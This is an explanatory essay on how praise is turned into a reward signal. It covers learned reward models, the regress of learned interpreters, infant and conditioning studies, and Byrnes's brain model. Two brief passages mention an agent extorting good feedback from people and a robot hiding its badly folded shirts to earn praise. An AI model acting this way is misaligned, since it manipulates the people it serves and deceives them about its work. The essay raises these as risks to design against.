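# How praise becomes reward: whether the converting mechanism is learned, and what would keep it stable

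## The question: what trains the process that turns praise into reward?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a number called the reward. When a learner acts and receives a reward, the learning algorithm makes what the learner just did more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. Computer scientists build programs that learn this way, and many psychologists and neuroscientists describe animals and people in similar terms. The reward is easy to supply in a board game, where it can be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but harder to supply from praise. Suppose a household robot folds a shirt and its owner says "nice work". The robot receives only a sound, which has to be converted into a number before the learning algorithm can use it. That number should be positive if the owner was pleased and negative if the owner was being sarcastic because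 the shirt is inside out.

The number is the *reward signal*, and the process that computes it from whatever the learner senses, thinks or does is the *reward function*. The sound by itself contains no reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward system as a possible model for AI, writes in *Social drives 1* (2025) that cheese is not a reward, though eating cheese will probably cause reward signals in the brain of a hungry mouse. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh and colleagues, 2010) similarly divides the learner's surroundings into an external and an internal environment, with all reward coming from the internal one. The robot hears "Nice work" from its external environment, and its internal environment then produces the +1.

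Some parts of a robot's reward function, such as a penalty for a flat battery, need no understanding of people. This report calls the part that turns smiles, frowns and remarks into reward the *reward interpreter*. When the interpreter is a trained network that predicts how people would rate a piece of behaviour, engineers call it a *reward model*.

### Predicting praise and recognising it

The robot also needs to look ahead, so it uses a *value function*, a learned prediction of future reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, defines the value of a situation as the reward we expect to follow it. Value functions are easy to confuse with reward interpreters because both deal with praise and both may be learned.

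A small calculation separates them. Let V be the value of "shirt folded, owner in the room" and let r be the reward signal that arrives. A simple learning rule moves V a tenth of the way towards r each time:

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

If the interpreter scores every "nice work" as +1, V climbs from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and on towards 1 as the robot learns to predict praise. If the owner then says "nice work" sarcastically about inside-out shirts, the interpreter still outputs +1, because it responds to the words and ignores the tone. The value of inside-out shirts climbs towards 1 as well. The value function is working correctly, since its job is to predict r, and r is +1. This could go on for years without changing the interpreter, because the rule updates V and takes r as given. To learn what counts as praise, the robot would have to change the process that produces r, which requires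 some evidence that +1 was wrong.

The same difference appears with new forms of praise. Suppose the owner starts giving a thumbs-up instead of speaking. The value function may at first treat the gesture as good, because it occurs in similar situations. But if the interpreter outputs no reward for it, the prediction repeatedly fails and the robot unlearns it. The robot will keep valuing the gesture only if the interpreter itself generalises from spoken praise to the gesture. Byrnes calls this generalisation upstream of the reward signal, as opposed to downstream. In his everyday human example, a person puzzles over an important colleague's remark, realises an hour later that it was a compliment, and feels the reward then. The person has heard nothing new, so on his account the human interpreter must take thoughts as input as well as sounds.

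The reward function and the value function can also score the same act differently. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The reward function would score the drug highly, but the value function gives the plan of taking it a low score, and the value function determines what they do. Byrnes also calls the value function the "learned reward model", whereas engineers who train language models use "reward model" for the thing that supplies the reward.

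### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are the most widely used learned interpreters. Lambert (2025) describes the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. The reward model is typically another language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score per answer. Training treats the person's choice as a noisy measurement of hidden quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, the probability that the person prefers an answer with score a to an answer with score b is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Training minimizes the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the two scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the model gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred. If the person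 chooses that answer, the loss is 0.31 and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person chooses the other, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores towards each other nearly three times as hard. After many such comparisons, the scores rank answers roughly as the raters would, and a second round of training uses them as rewards.

Only the difference a − b enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, concludes that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. Someone therefore has to set the zero point by convention for a learner that treats positive numbers as encouragement and negative ones as discouragement.

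The recipe also depends on a loss function, which a programmer wrote and nobody trained. This function determines whether a click on the left-hand answer raises or lowers that answer's score. If the two scores in the formula were swapped, the same clicks would train a model to give its highest scores to the worst answers.

### The regress

Back to the robot, whose owner has no buttons to click and simply talks. If its interpreter is to learn, the need for interpretation repeats:

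1. The owner says "nice work". An interpreter turns the remark into a reward signal.
2. Suppose that interpreter learns. Then something must sometimes indicate that its last number was wrong. Perhaps the robot folds another shirt inside out, and the owner frowns.
3. The frown is one more thing the robot sees. A further process has to turn it into a correction, such as "lower the score for that tone of voice".
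4. Suppose the further process learns too. Then it needs corrections of its own, and something to read those, and so on upwards.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, describe the same regress in animals. If learning changes an animal's behaviour, some system must evaluate the changes, and if that system is also learned, another must guide its learning. They conclude that at least one such system cannot be learned. This follows if each learned system is trained by a new one, but an interpreter can also supply part of its own training signal. Counting that case, the regress can end in four ways.

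In the simplest case, the interpreter that turns praise into reward is hardwired, so nothing trains it. A programmer writes a fixed table in which "nice work" is worth +1. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, observes that reward signals in research mostly come from functions that people program explicitly, and argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if each new environment first requires one. A fixed table for praise would soon fail, because it has no entry for sarcasm or for new slang that the owner's children use.

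A hardwired mechanism can instead train the interpreter. Reward models are trained this way, with a fixed loss function. In Byrnes's hypothesis about people, innate brain circuits train learned predictors. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a version for agents that learn throughout their lives. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs the reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction is then used to fine-tune the network, so a small amount of human feedback guides a large amount of automatic learning.

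An outer loop can train the process that turns praise into reward more slowly, over many learners' lifetimes. Evolution is the natural example, and engineers imitate it with meta-learning, which adjusts the reward function according to how well each learner performs over its lifetime. For example, robots that mistake sarcasm for praise would learn to fold shirts badly, and their maker would discontinue them. The loop still needs a measure of success that isn't learned, which is reproductive success for animals and might be sales for robots.

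Finally, in a closed loop, the interpreter helps to train itself. Language models that grade their own answers are a current example. If the robot scores a sarcastic remark +1 and adds that score to its training examples, the mistaken score becomes evidence that the remark was praise.

Real systems mix hardwired and learned teachers. In people, evolution presumably built whatever hardwired teacher there is. A reward model's teacher is only partly hardwired, because the loss function is fixed but the raters' standards, which they learned from other people, may change.

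Byrnes thinks the reward function is an input to learning and is not itself learned, although it can contain separate learning algorithms. For any single learner, the first part of this view is true almost by definition, as the rule for V showed. Sutton and Barto use a related convention, placing the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. The second part reopens the question, because something must train the inner learner. In a footnote, Byrnes asks what any such learner's training data and loss function are. He reads Silver and Sutton's proposal, with some doubt about whether he has understood it, as a small learner inside the reward function of a large one. Two buttons, "good" and "bad", train the small learner, which sets the weights on perhaps 100 measurements of the world. The large learner receives the result as its reward. In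 this design the data are button presses, and a hard-wired rule counts a press of "good" in favour of the current weights, so the regress stops one level up. If the buttons were replaced with a microphone that picks up "nice work", the regress would continue, because something would have to decide what the remark meant.

Byrnes's main objection to the proposal is that every reward function the small learner could choose would make a powerful agent dangerous, so choosing well doesn't help. Silver and Sutton's network could in principle represent far more than a weighted sum of 100 measurements, which weakens the objection as stated. Byrnes would reply that an agent rewarded for good feedback can extort it from people. Whoever is right, the same kind of argument applies to less powerful systems, because even perfect training can't make an interpreter use tone of voice if it has no way to represent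 it.

### Three things "stable" can mean

Calling a learned interpreter "stable" could mean that it has any of three properties, and a system can have one without the others. Let s be the score the robot's interpreter gives to a sarcastic "nice work", for which the right score is −1. Suppose each correction moves s a tenth of the way towards some target t, by the same kind of rule as before.

The weakest property is that s stops changing. An engineer can guarantee this by switching learning off, and if s was +1 at the time, it stays +1. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) also considers switching off learning in the value function, to keep an agent from learning to exploit errors in its reward. He thinks that stopping all such learning after a set time is too crude, and that even selective stopping has the drawback of making the result depend on the order in which things happened to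 the agent.

A more demanding property is that s returns to its earlier value after a disturbance. Say a visiting prankster drags s from −1 up to −0.5. If the owner's real reactions keep supplying t = −1, the error shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.17 after ten corrections. These reactions provide *outside correction*, a training signal for the interpreter that does not come from its own output. If the interpreter instead supplies its own target, so that t = s, the update is zero and s stays at −0.5 until the next prankster moves it. Small errors can add up this way without limit, and this gradual, uncorrected change is called *drift*.

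Most people want a robot that listens to praise to have an s that keeps tracking what the teacher meant. Suppose the family comes to use a flat "nice work" as an affectionate joke, worth perhaps +0.3. An interpreter that trains on last year's recordings recovers from every prank and returns to −1, which is now wrong. A frozen s therefore can't track what the teacher means once that meaning changes. Lambert raises this problem for language models in *Lecture 8*, noting that preferences are not stable over time and context, while the common practice is to collect a label once and train on it repeatedly.

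Fresh labels do not guarantee tracking either. Silver and Sutton distinguish a judgement made in advance, such as an expert's opinion of a cake recipe, from a report of what followed, such as whether the cake tasted good. "Nice work" could be either. The owner may be praising how the fold looks or, the next morning, a shirt without creases. An interpreter that cannot tell which will reward the wrong thing even when the praise is sincere. Anca Dragan, whose Berkeley students worked on several early methods for learning rewards from people, describes the field's move from hand-written to learned objectives in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* and says the problem is still not solved.

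### What to decide, and in what order

Anyone specifying a reward interpreter, or judging an existing one, has to make a series of decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. Find the step at which praise becomes a number, and separate it from the value function. Evidence that a system has learned to expect praise is not evidence that its interpreter has learned anything.
2. List the parts of the interpreter that change with experience, and when they change. Some may learn only before release.
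3. For each of those parts, name the training data and the loss function. Then ask what produces them, and continue upwards until the chain reaches a fixed rule, an outer loop or the interpreter itself.
4. Check that training can reach an acceptable interpreter at all, given what the interpreter can sense and represent.
5. Choose which kind of stability the application needs. A robot that serves one family for ten years needs tracking, and somebody must then go on supplying outside correction.
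6. Work out what the learner can do to the feedback. A robot that hides its badly folded shirts will also hear "nice work".
7. Decide how to measure success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, by whether its stated probabilities match how often people actually agree, and by the behaviour it produces, and advises against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of quality. If the aim is tracking, the held-back comparisons must also be recent.

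## Testing whether a response to praise is inborn or learned

People already have a reward interpreter that handles praise, so a designer can study it as a working example. The designer most needs to know which parts a child has at birth, because those may have to be built by hand, while the rest can be left to learning. Psychologists usually start by asking whether praise *reinforces*, meaning that people do more of whatever was praised. Smiles and brain activity in response to praise are weaker evidence, because someone can recognise approval without doing anything to get more of it.

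Four tests help to separate an inborn response from a learned one, and each can mislead.

| Test | Inborn response | Learned response | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stimulus reinforce before any pairing with another reward? | Yes | No | Pairing may start before birth |
| Does pairing create the effect? | Pairing is unnecessary | Yes | People bring earlier pairings into the laboratory |
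| Does the effect fade when pairing stops? | No | Usually | Everyday life may continue the pairing |
| Does it hold across cultures and languages? | Yes | Only where experience is similar | Infants everywhere may have similar experiences |

A response can also be partly inborn. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, calls an outcome an innate incentive if evolution made it attractive or aversive to a whole species, and an acquired incentive if it was neutral until the individual learned to want or avoid it. Food is an innate incentive by this definition, yet animals still have to learn when it is worth having. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. When the lever no longer delivered food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. The full rats stopped early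 only when pressing still produced food, because they could then find out what it was like to eat it on a full stomach.

### How a neutral sound becomes rewarding

A *conditioned reinforcer* is a stimulus that became rewarding by being paired with something already rewarding. B. F. Skinner gave the classic demonstration in 1938. Hungry rats first heard a click just before each delivery of food. Skinner then stopped the food and put in a lever that produced only the click, and the rats pressed it more and more.

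A value function can produce this result without any change in the reward function. Let V be the value of the click, and let food give a reward of 1. The updating rule from the robot example, which psychologists know as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, brings V to about 0.8 after 15 pairings. In temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, a rise in predicted reward is itself a learning signal:

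learning signal = r + V(after) − V(before)

Pressing the lever takes the rat from a situation worth 0 to a click worth 0.8. The learning signal is 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so pressing becomes more likely even though r is zero. But each click without food also lowers V, first to 0.72, then to 0.65, and to 0.28 after ten clicks. Pressing should therefore die away, and it usually does, a process psychologists call *extinction*.

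If a reward interpreter had instead learned to output +1 for the click, the click would keep rewarding the rat even without food. Fading is therefore the most informative of the four tests for a designer. The test needs some care, because an extinguished response to a conditioned signal can return in a different room, or after time passes in the same room.

Rigoli argues that conditioning changes the reward function. His main evidence is an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues (2005), who taught rats that a visual signal predicted sugar water, then made the sugar water repellent by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the signal. Rigoli concludes that the signal had become an end in itself, not merely a way of getting sugar. But by "reward function" he means the numbers a planner attaches to outcomes, which can include stored values. If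 the term is reserved for the process that trains those values, the experiment is less conclusive, because the rats had stored a high V for the signal before the sickness and nothing had yet lowered it.

Value can also pass from one signal to another. Rescorla (1980) taught animals that one signal predicted food and that a tone predicted that signal, then made the food unattractive. The animals stopped responding to the first signal but kept responding to the tone. Praise could be several such steps away from food or comfort, which might help explain why people want it when it brings them nothing else. Rigoli notes that nobody has yet tested whether animals would work to hear the tone.

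### Attempts to make praise reinforcing

Textbooks often say that praise becomes a conditioned reinforcer simply by being paired with existing reinforcers. *A comparison of two pairing procedures to establish praise as a reinforcer* (Dozier, Iwata and colleagues, 2012) tested whether pairing is enough in 12 people with intellectual disabilities, aged 17 to 56. Praise had no effect on any of them in a five-minute trial beforehand. For each person, the researchers chose ten phrases he or she was unlikely to have heard before, such as "you go girl", and therapists spoke them enthusiastically.

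In the first study, a therapist praised each of four people every 15 seconds and immediately gave them a favourite food, whatever they were doing. After every 200 pairings, the therapist tested whether praise alone would increase a simple action such as touching the toes. Three of the four showed no appreciable increase, after 1,800, 2,400 and 1,600 pairings. The fourth responded at first, but the effect did not last.

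In the second study, eight other people received praise and food together, but only when they performed the target action. The therapists then stopped the food and alternated sessions of praise alone with sessions in which the action earned nothing. Four people almost completely stopped performing the action in both kinds of session. The other four kept performing it for praise alone, but did so less often when it earned nothing. For these four, praise also increased two other actions that had never earned food.

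Too few learners took part to conclude that praise has to follow from something the learner did. If both methods worked equally well, chance alone would put all four successes in the larger group about one time in seven. Dozier and colleagues also say they did not design the studies as a direct comparison.

The four successes are still hard to explain with a value function alone, which predicts that praise without food should lose its effect. The interpreter itself may have changed, or pairing may have revived something these people had learned long before, since the phrases were new to them but friendly voices and eye contact were not. An older experiment by Lovaas and colleagues (1966), which Dozier and colleagues describe, supports continued dependence on food. Participants first learned that the word "good" signalled that approaching the experimenter would bring something to eat. They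 then pressed a lever to hear "good" for many sessions while the word still signalled food at other times, but eventually stopped once it no longer did.

Later attempts have also had mixed results. In *The Effects of Contingent Pairing on Establishing Praise as a Reinforcer*, children with autism pressed a button more often for praise after sessions in which pressing had earned both praise and another reward. Six such sessions in a row worked better than three, as would be expected if the response to praise is learned. Collins (2012), in *Establishing conditioned reinforcers via a schedule thinning procedure*, gradually made the other reward rarer and had moderate success with two participants and none with a third. She also tested a non-social stimulus, which did no better or worse than praise. If people were born ready to learn from praise in particular, praise should have done better,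 though a study of three participants could easily miss the difference.

All these experiments began with people for whom praise did not work. They show that pairing can make praise rewarding for some people, but not how it becomes rewarding for everyone else. The participants may differ less from other people than they seem to, because praise does not reward all young children either. *An Evaluation of Praise as a Reinforcer for Preschoolers’ Behavior* cites studies in which praise worked only after pairing, and others in which social attention, including praise, increased problem behaviour.

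### What infants respond to

Infants have had less time to learn, so they are better subjects for the first test. Fernald (1993), in *Approval and disapproval*, played recordings of approving and prohibiting speech to 120 five-month-olds. The recordings were in English, nonsense English, or German, Italian or Japanese, which the infants did not know. The infants smiled more at approval, and any displeasure was more likely to follow a prohibition. These differences were small, but they appeared for every language except Japanese. They also appeared for the nonsense English, so the infants can't have been relying on the words. The differences disappeared when the speakers used the tone adults use with one another.

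By five months, however, an infant has often heard approval while being fed and cuddled. The Japanese result would make sense if the infants had learned the melodies of approval from English and could recognize them only in similar-sounding languages. An inborn detector that responds weakly to Japanese speech would also explain it.

Testing newborns doesn't rule out learning, because they have already heard voices in the womb. Hearing begins to work between the 24th and 28th weeks of pregnancy, and the womb muffles words but lets melody and rhythm through. Silvestri, Polver and colleagues (2026), in *First Sounds of Emotion*, gave 43 newborns, on average 50 hours old, a pacifier that recorded their sucking. The babies sucked about 40 times a minute during happy Italian sentences, about 35 times during neutral or sad ones, and about 41 times in silence, so the happy sentences did not increase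 sucking and the other two kinds reduced it. The type of emotion explained only about 1% of the variation. All the babies had heard only Italian before birth, and the researchers accept either an inborn preference or familiarity as an explanation.

Mastropieri (1996), in *The influence of prenatal experience on differential responsiveness to vocal expressions*, tested the two explanations by varying the language newborns heard. Newborns of English-speaking mothers responded differently to different emotions in English speech but showed no clear difference with Spanish speech, and newborns of Spanish-speaking mothers showed no clear difference with English. She concluded that the newborns had learned before birth, possibly because particular melodies of speech kept coinciding with other events the fetus could sense. If so, the kind of pairing Skinner used on his rats begins in the womb. However,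 finding no clear difference is weak evidence, because newborns' responses are faint and variable even in the familiar language.

Other findings fit an inborn timetable as well as they fit learning. *Sensitivity to vocal emotions emerges in newborns at 37 weeks gestational age* describes brain recordings from 120 babies born after 35 to 40 weeks of pregnancy and tested within a day of birth. Only those born at 37 weeks or later distinguished happy from neutral syllables, and they did not distinguish artificial sounds with the same pitch. A detector may mature at 37 weeks, but the babies born later had also spent more weeks listening, so the study cannot separate maturation from learning. *Newborns’ attention to socio-emotional prosodic cues from voices* (Silvestri, Polver and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which babies sucked more during a nursery rhyme if their mothers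 remembered talking to them more often during pregnancy. That too suggests learning, although mothers who talk more to their unborn children may also differ from other mothers in many other ways.

Very few of these studies measured reinforcement. Spence and Freeman did, and found that newborns' preference for the mother's voice disappears when she whispers. Whispered voices did not reinforce newborns' behaviour, although the babies could hear them and tell them apart. Whispering removes the voice's pitch, one of the features that reach the fetus.

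The evidence on faces is less clear. *Defining Social Reward* (Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues) describes an unresolved dispute over whether people have a biological preference for happy faces and touch, or learn early in infancy to value company because it brings food and shelter. Face and voice may work best together. Werker, Pegg and McLeod (1994) describe infants whose emotional preference for speech addressed to infants was strongest when they could both see and hear the speaker. Eye contact is harder to isolate because it usually comes with a face and a voice. Some of its meaning is certainly learned, since how much is polite depends on the other person's rank.

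### Why brain scans do not settle it

Brain imaging may not settle whether the response to praise is inborn or learned. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned 19 people while they won money and while they learned that others thought well of them. Both activated overlapping parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. The researchers took this as support for a "common neural currency", meaning that the brain represents different rewards on one scale.

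The overlap does not show whether the response to praise is inborn or learned, because the striatum also responds to money, which people have to learn to value. Rigoli adds that conditioned reinforcement depends on the same network of regions as other rewards. The claim of a single currency is also less secure than the overlap suggests, since an area that appears as one on a scan can contain two populations of neurons. Nine years later, *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards* (Wake and Izuma, 2017) still described it as uncertain whether the brain processes different types of reward in a uniform way.

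Another problem is that "social reward" means different things in different experiments. Stijovic and colleagues reviewed 384 experiments described as studies of social reward, with 42,118 human and animal subjects. In human studies the term covered smiles, attractive faces, signs of approval and sharing personal information, usually presented as pictures or text on a screen. Rodent studies used live play, grooming and huddling. The measures varied just as much, from activity in the striatum to the time an animal spent in a place where it had met a companion. Rats may well have an inborn liking for warmth and touch, but that is little evidence about whether a response to praise on a screen is inborn. The reviewers propose describing each reward by how many senses it involves and whether the two parties are interacting, which would at least show when two experiments test different things.

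### Rewards that people adopt on instruction

People can adopt a reward because somebody tells them to, but the four tests allow only for rewards that are inborn or built up by pairing. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, asked volunteers to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some rounds, a correct answer earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract image that the screen had just labelled "goal", while a wrong answer produced a "nongoal" image. The volunteers learned from these images at once, though they had never seen them paired with anything of value.

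In the first experiment, 54 people were less accurate when learning from goal images than from points, even when they had only one goal to remember. Their accuracy fell further as the number of goals rose from one to four. Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold the goal in working memory, which takes up capacity they need for learning the keys. In their account, people with practice replace the goal with a short rule such as "purple is good", which they can store and apply automatically. The researchers call this *reward function compression*.

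The second experiment tested the idea on 51 people, using simple figures that varied in shape, colour and filling. In some rounds a single feature separated goals from nongoals, while in others people had to consider all three. People learned better when one feature was enough. Familiarity with the images can't explain the difference, because both kinds of round had the same number of goal figures and showed them equally often. People who were quicker to recognise goal images as good also tended to learn the keys better, which fits the proposal but could have other causes.

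This complicates the first test, because a stimulus can reinforce without any pairing even when the response to it is not inborn. A student who moves to Britain and hears that "not bad" is high praise may be pleased by it the same afternoon. Compression also carries a risk that the experiments did not examine, because a short rule drops details that have not mattered so far. The rule "nice work is good" drops the tone of voice, so someone who relies on it will mistake sarcasm for praise, as the household robot does.

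### Are people born with a psychology of norms?

What earns praise depends largely on *norms*, a community's rules about what is required, allowed or forbidden. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues against the nativist view that people genetically inherit mental machinery specialised for learning and following such rules. She thinks people inherit general learning processes, which many species share and use for many purposes. In her account, the part specific to norms is a "cognitive gadget", a way of thinking that children build from reasoning and their understanding of other minds as they interact with the people around them.

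Heyes takes the nativist case mainly from Sripada and Stich (2006). Every known culture has norms, and children respond to them early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something the wrong way, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish an unfair division between two other people. Adults cooperate with strangers in one-off anonymous games, so they seem to treat following norms as an end in itself. She first objects to defining norms as rules. We know what a written rule is, but it is unclear what would make something in the head a rule, and a theory that starts from rules assumes part of what it should explain.

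The evidence also leaves room for learning. By the age of three, children have had years of praise and correction, so what they do at that age could be learned. Norms could be universal because every community teaches them. Even following a norm for its own sake does not require a special mechanism, since Parkinson's rats worked for a signal that had lost its original purpose.

A nativist can reply that general learning processes are common among animals while norms are rare or absent outside our species, so people must have something extra. Heyes agrees that people have something extra but thinks children get it from their culture. To decide between these views, researchers would need to compare what children can do with how much instruction and correction they have received. Both sides accept that children learn the content of their norms, which includes most of what a robot would need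 to know about when praise is due.

### Tone, words and people

An inborn starting point is most plausible for tone of voice and facial expression. Infants respond to tone within days of birth, long before they understand words. However, the effects are small, and familiarity explains much of the newborn evidence at least as well as an inborn response does. Enthusiastic voices also did not reinforce any of the 12 people in the pairing studies at first, but the researchers had selected them for that reason. This evidence supports at most a rough inborn sensitivity, perhaps from innate circuits like those Byrnes proposes, which experience then sharpens.

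People learn what words of praise mean, but how they learn it is an open question. About half of the people who earned food together with praise learned it that way, and others can learn it in a moment from an explanation. For most children, the most likely source is tone, since parents tend to say "good girl" warmly. If so, a child who only ever heard "nice work" in a mocking voice should come to dislike the phrase, and a warm tone should make a new phrase reinforcing without any food. The second prediction would be easy to test.

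People also largely learn whose praise counts, beginning with the preference for their mother's voice. Later, they may learn to value someone's approval because it has predicted good things, or by copying others who value it. Rigoli calls the second process imitative incentive learning. The evidence for learning whose praise counts is the most indirect, because the pairing studies tested whether praise works, not who has to give it. In a direct test, several strangers would give the same compliment, but only one stranger's approval would lead to anything good. Researchers would then compare how much each stranger's praise increases a new behaviour.

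## A hardwired teacher with learned predictors: Byrnes's model of the brain

If newborns have only a rough sensitivity to voices and faces, something has to connect that sensitivity to the compliments that please an adult, such as a dry remark in an email. Steven Byrnes has the most detailed proposal for how the brain does this. In his model, genes build fixed circuits, which train a set of learned predictors. The predictors' outputs then feed back into the fixed circuits and help determine the reward. Nobody has yet found most of the fixed circuits that the approval part of the model needs, but the proposal is specific enough for an engineer to copy or reject it part by part.

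### Concepts without labels

Byrnes divides the brain according to which parts learn from scratch. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he puts more than 90% of the brain in the learning part, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits. These circuits produce reactions such as hunger, pain and flinching, and they form the core of the reward function.

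This division creates a problem for any reward that depends on understanding something. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute. Your cortex represents the news as a pattern of active neurons, and which neurons are involved depends on what you have learned since birth. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), where he sets out his account of approval, Byrnes compares the cortex's knowledge to a vast list of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The genes can't contain the rule "give a reward when pattern 387294 is active", because the meaning of that pattern differs from person to person. A rule based on the rough location of the activity wouldn't help much either, because the news that Fang thinks you are cute would be the same kind of information in the same areas, yet you might not care about it.

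The household robot has the same problem if its network learns from scratch. The trained network may contain a pattern that means "my owner is pleased", but a programmer who writes the reward function before training cannot know where that pattern will be.

### How a short-term predictor learns

Byrnes's solution begins with a small learning circuit called a short-term predictor, which he describes in *Intro to brain like AGI safety 4 the short term predictor* (revised 2026). It has three connections. The *context* is any collection of signals that might be useful, including the unlabelled patterns in the cortex. The *output* is the prediction. The *supervisor* is the signal to be predicted, which arrives a fraction of a second later and shows what the output should have been.

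Suppose a golfer often hears someone yell "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits him in the face. The blow triggers a hardwired flinch, and the flinch signal acts as the supervisor for the predictor. The predictor strengthens its connections to the context signals that were active just before the blow, so the golfer soon flinches at the shout. The genes could also build a flinch detector directly, such as one that responds to any rapidly growing blob. That detector would work from birth, while the predictor must first learn from a few blows, but only the predictor can use a learned concept such as "I am playing golf".

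This avoids the labelling problem, because the genes do not have to specify which pattern means golf. They only have to connect the supervisor and the output to the flinch circuit, and learning then finds the useful patterns. The output has a fixed meaning even though the inputs have none at birth. The supervisor also carries more information than a reward would, because it shows what the right output was, while a reward of −1 shows only that something went wrong.

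One reader of the essay doubted that the hypothalamus and brainstem could produce anything complicated without help from learning. He pointed to newborn opossums, which climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat after less than two weeks in the womb. Byrnes replied by citing an experiment by Carter and colleagues (1982), in which infant rats appeared to suckle normally after losing their cortex. Byrnes accepts that this is not conclusive, because the rats still had other learning areas. He also accepts that a predictor might start life with some useful connections, although he would bet against it in people. Such a predictor would still need a supervisor to stay accurate.

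### Overrides and the fear of heights

A predictor that works 0.3 seconds ahead cannot prepare the body for a meal ten minutes away. Byrnes extends its range by adding a switch that a hardwired circuit controls. In *override mode*, the circuit has direct evidence, such as food in the mouth, and sets the body's reaction regardless of the prediction. This reaction also serves as the predictor's training signal. In *defer-to-predictor mode*, the usual setting, the circuit has no such evidence, so the predictor's output sets the reaction and also serves as the predictor's own training signal.

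Byrnes illustrates the switch with a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights in high school but wanted to join a stage crew. A teacher told him to stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. Burns was still panicking after about ten minutes, but a few minutes later the fear suddenly vanished, and from then on he loved climbing ladders.

Let f be the fear that Burns's predictor outputs at the top of the ladder, starting at 0.9. As in the earlier examples, each update moves f a tenth of the way towards a target. While Burns stands still, his surroundings and thoughts hardly change, so f stays at 0.9. The target is also f, so each update is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0, and the predictor learns nothing however long he stands there. On Byrnes's account, a brainstem circuit then overrides the predictor because the alarm has lasted a long time and nothing has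 happened. The circuit forces heart rate and stress hormones back to normal, so the target becomes 0. After 20 updates f has fallen to 0.11, and Burns stays calm when the override ends.

Between overrides, this is the closed loop from the robot example, in which the interpreter supplied its own target and s never moved. The overrides add outside correction. When they are unpredictable, the output settles where the upward and downward corrections cancel. If three in ten overrides set the fear to 1 and the rest set it to 0, f ends up near 0.3.

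Between overrides, a lack of error shows only that the output matches itself 0.3 seconds later, not that it is right. In principle, an output that oscillated with a period of 0.3 seconds would also produce no error. Byrnes replies that a predictor with constant input should give constant output, which is true if the predictor has no memory of its own.

The ladder story fits the model closely, but a single remembered episode is weak evidence. Extinguished responses can also return, which should not happen if an override simply erased them. The model can explain a return in a different place if the place is part of the context, so that what is learned about a ladder in the theatre only partly carries over to a ladder at home. Fears that return in the same place after a few weeks are harder to explain this way.

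### What happens when the context changes

The predictor also learns between overrides when a person's situation changes, as it usually does. Suppose Burns's predictor outputs 0.2 while he is on the ground and 0.9 as he starts to climb. The new output becomes the target for the old one, so his fear on the ground beside a ladder rises from 0.2 to 0.27, although nothing bad has happened. Corrections run only from later outputs to earlier ones, because later outputs draw on more information. This form of temporal-difference learning lets an override influence predictions that come long before it.

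Textbook versions of this method pass information back by only one small time step with each experience. At 0.3 seconds a step, someone would need about ten million holidays to learn to look forward to one a month in advance. Byrnes answers that the context includes concepts that stay active over time. "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a single lunch can teach the predictor to respond on the bus.

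Learning from every change of context would also cause mistakes. Suppose you are doing algebra and wondering whether to take a square root when your phone alarm reminds you of an appointment. Your feelings about the appointment are unrelated to the square root, so the predictor should not learn from them. Byrnes suggests that the brain briefly switches learning off at such moments, but he does not explain in detail how it identifies them.

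He thinks the brain contains many of these loops side by side. One predicts how good or bad things will be overall, which is his version of the value function. When he feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater, this prediction keeps him walking for the 30 seconds before he feels any warmer. Other loops predict particular reactions, such as goosebumps or a release of stress hormones, and hardwired circuits use their outputs to calculate the reward. These loops are the learned part of his reward interpreter.

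### From a face to a reward

Byrnes thinks approval starts with noticing a person, which relies on crude detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices, human movement and eye contact. Any of these can switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person", which he now calls the social attention reflex. A short-term predictor learns which thoughts go with this signal, so a letter from a friend can switch it on too. In *Reward Function Design*, he adds that the predictor learns only while the detectors are responding to someone who is present. Otherwise, thinking about an absent friend would gradually train the predictor to stop responding to such thoughts, because no face is in view to set off the detectors.

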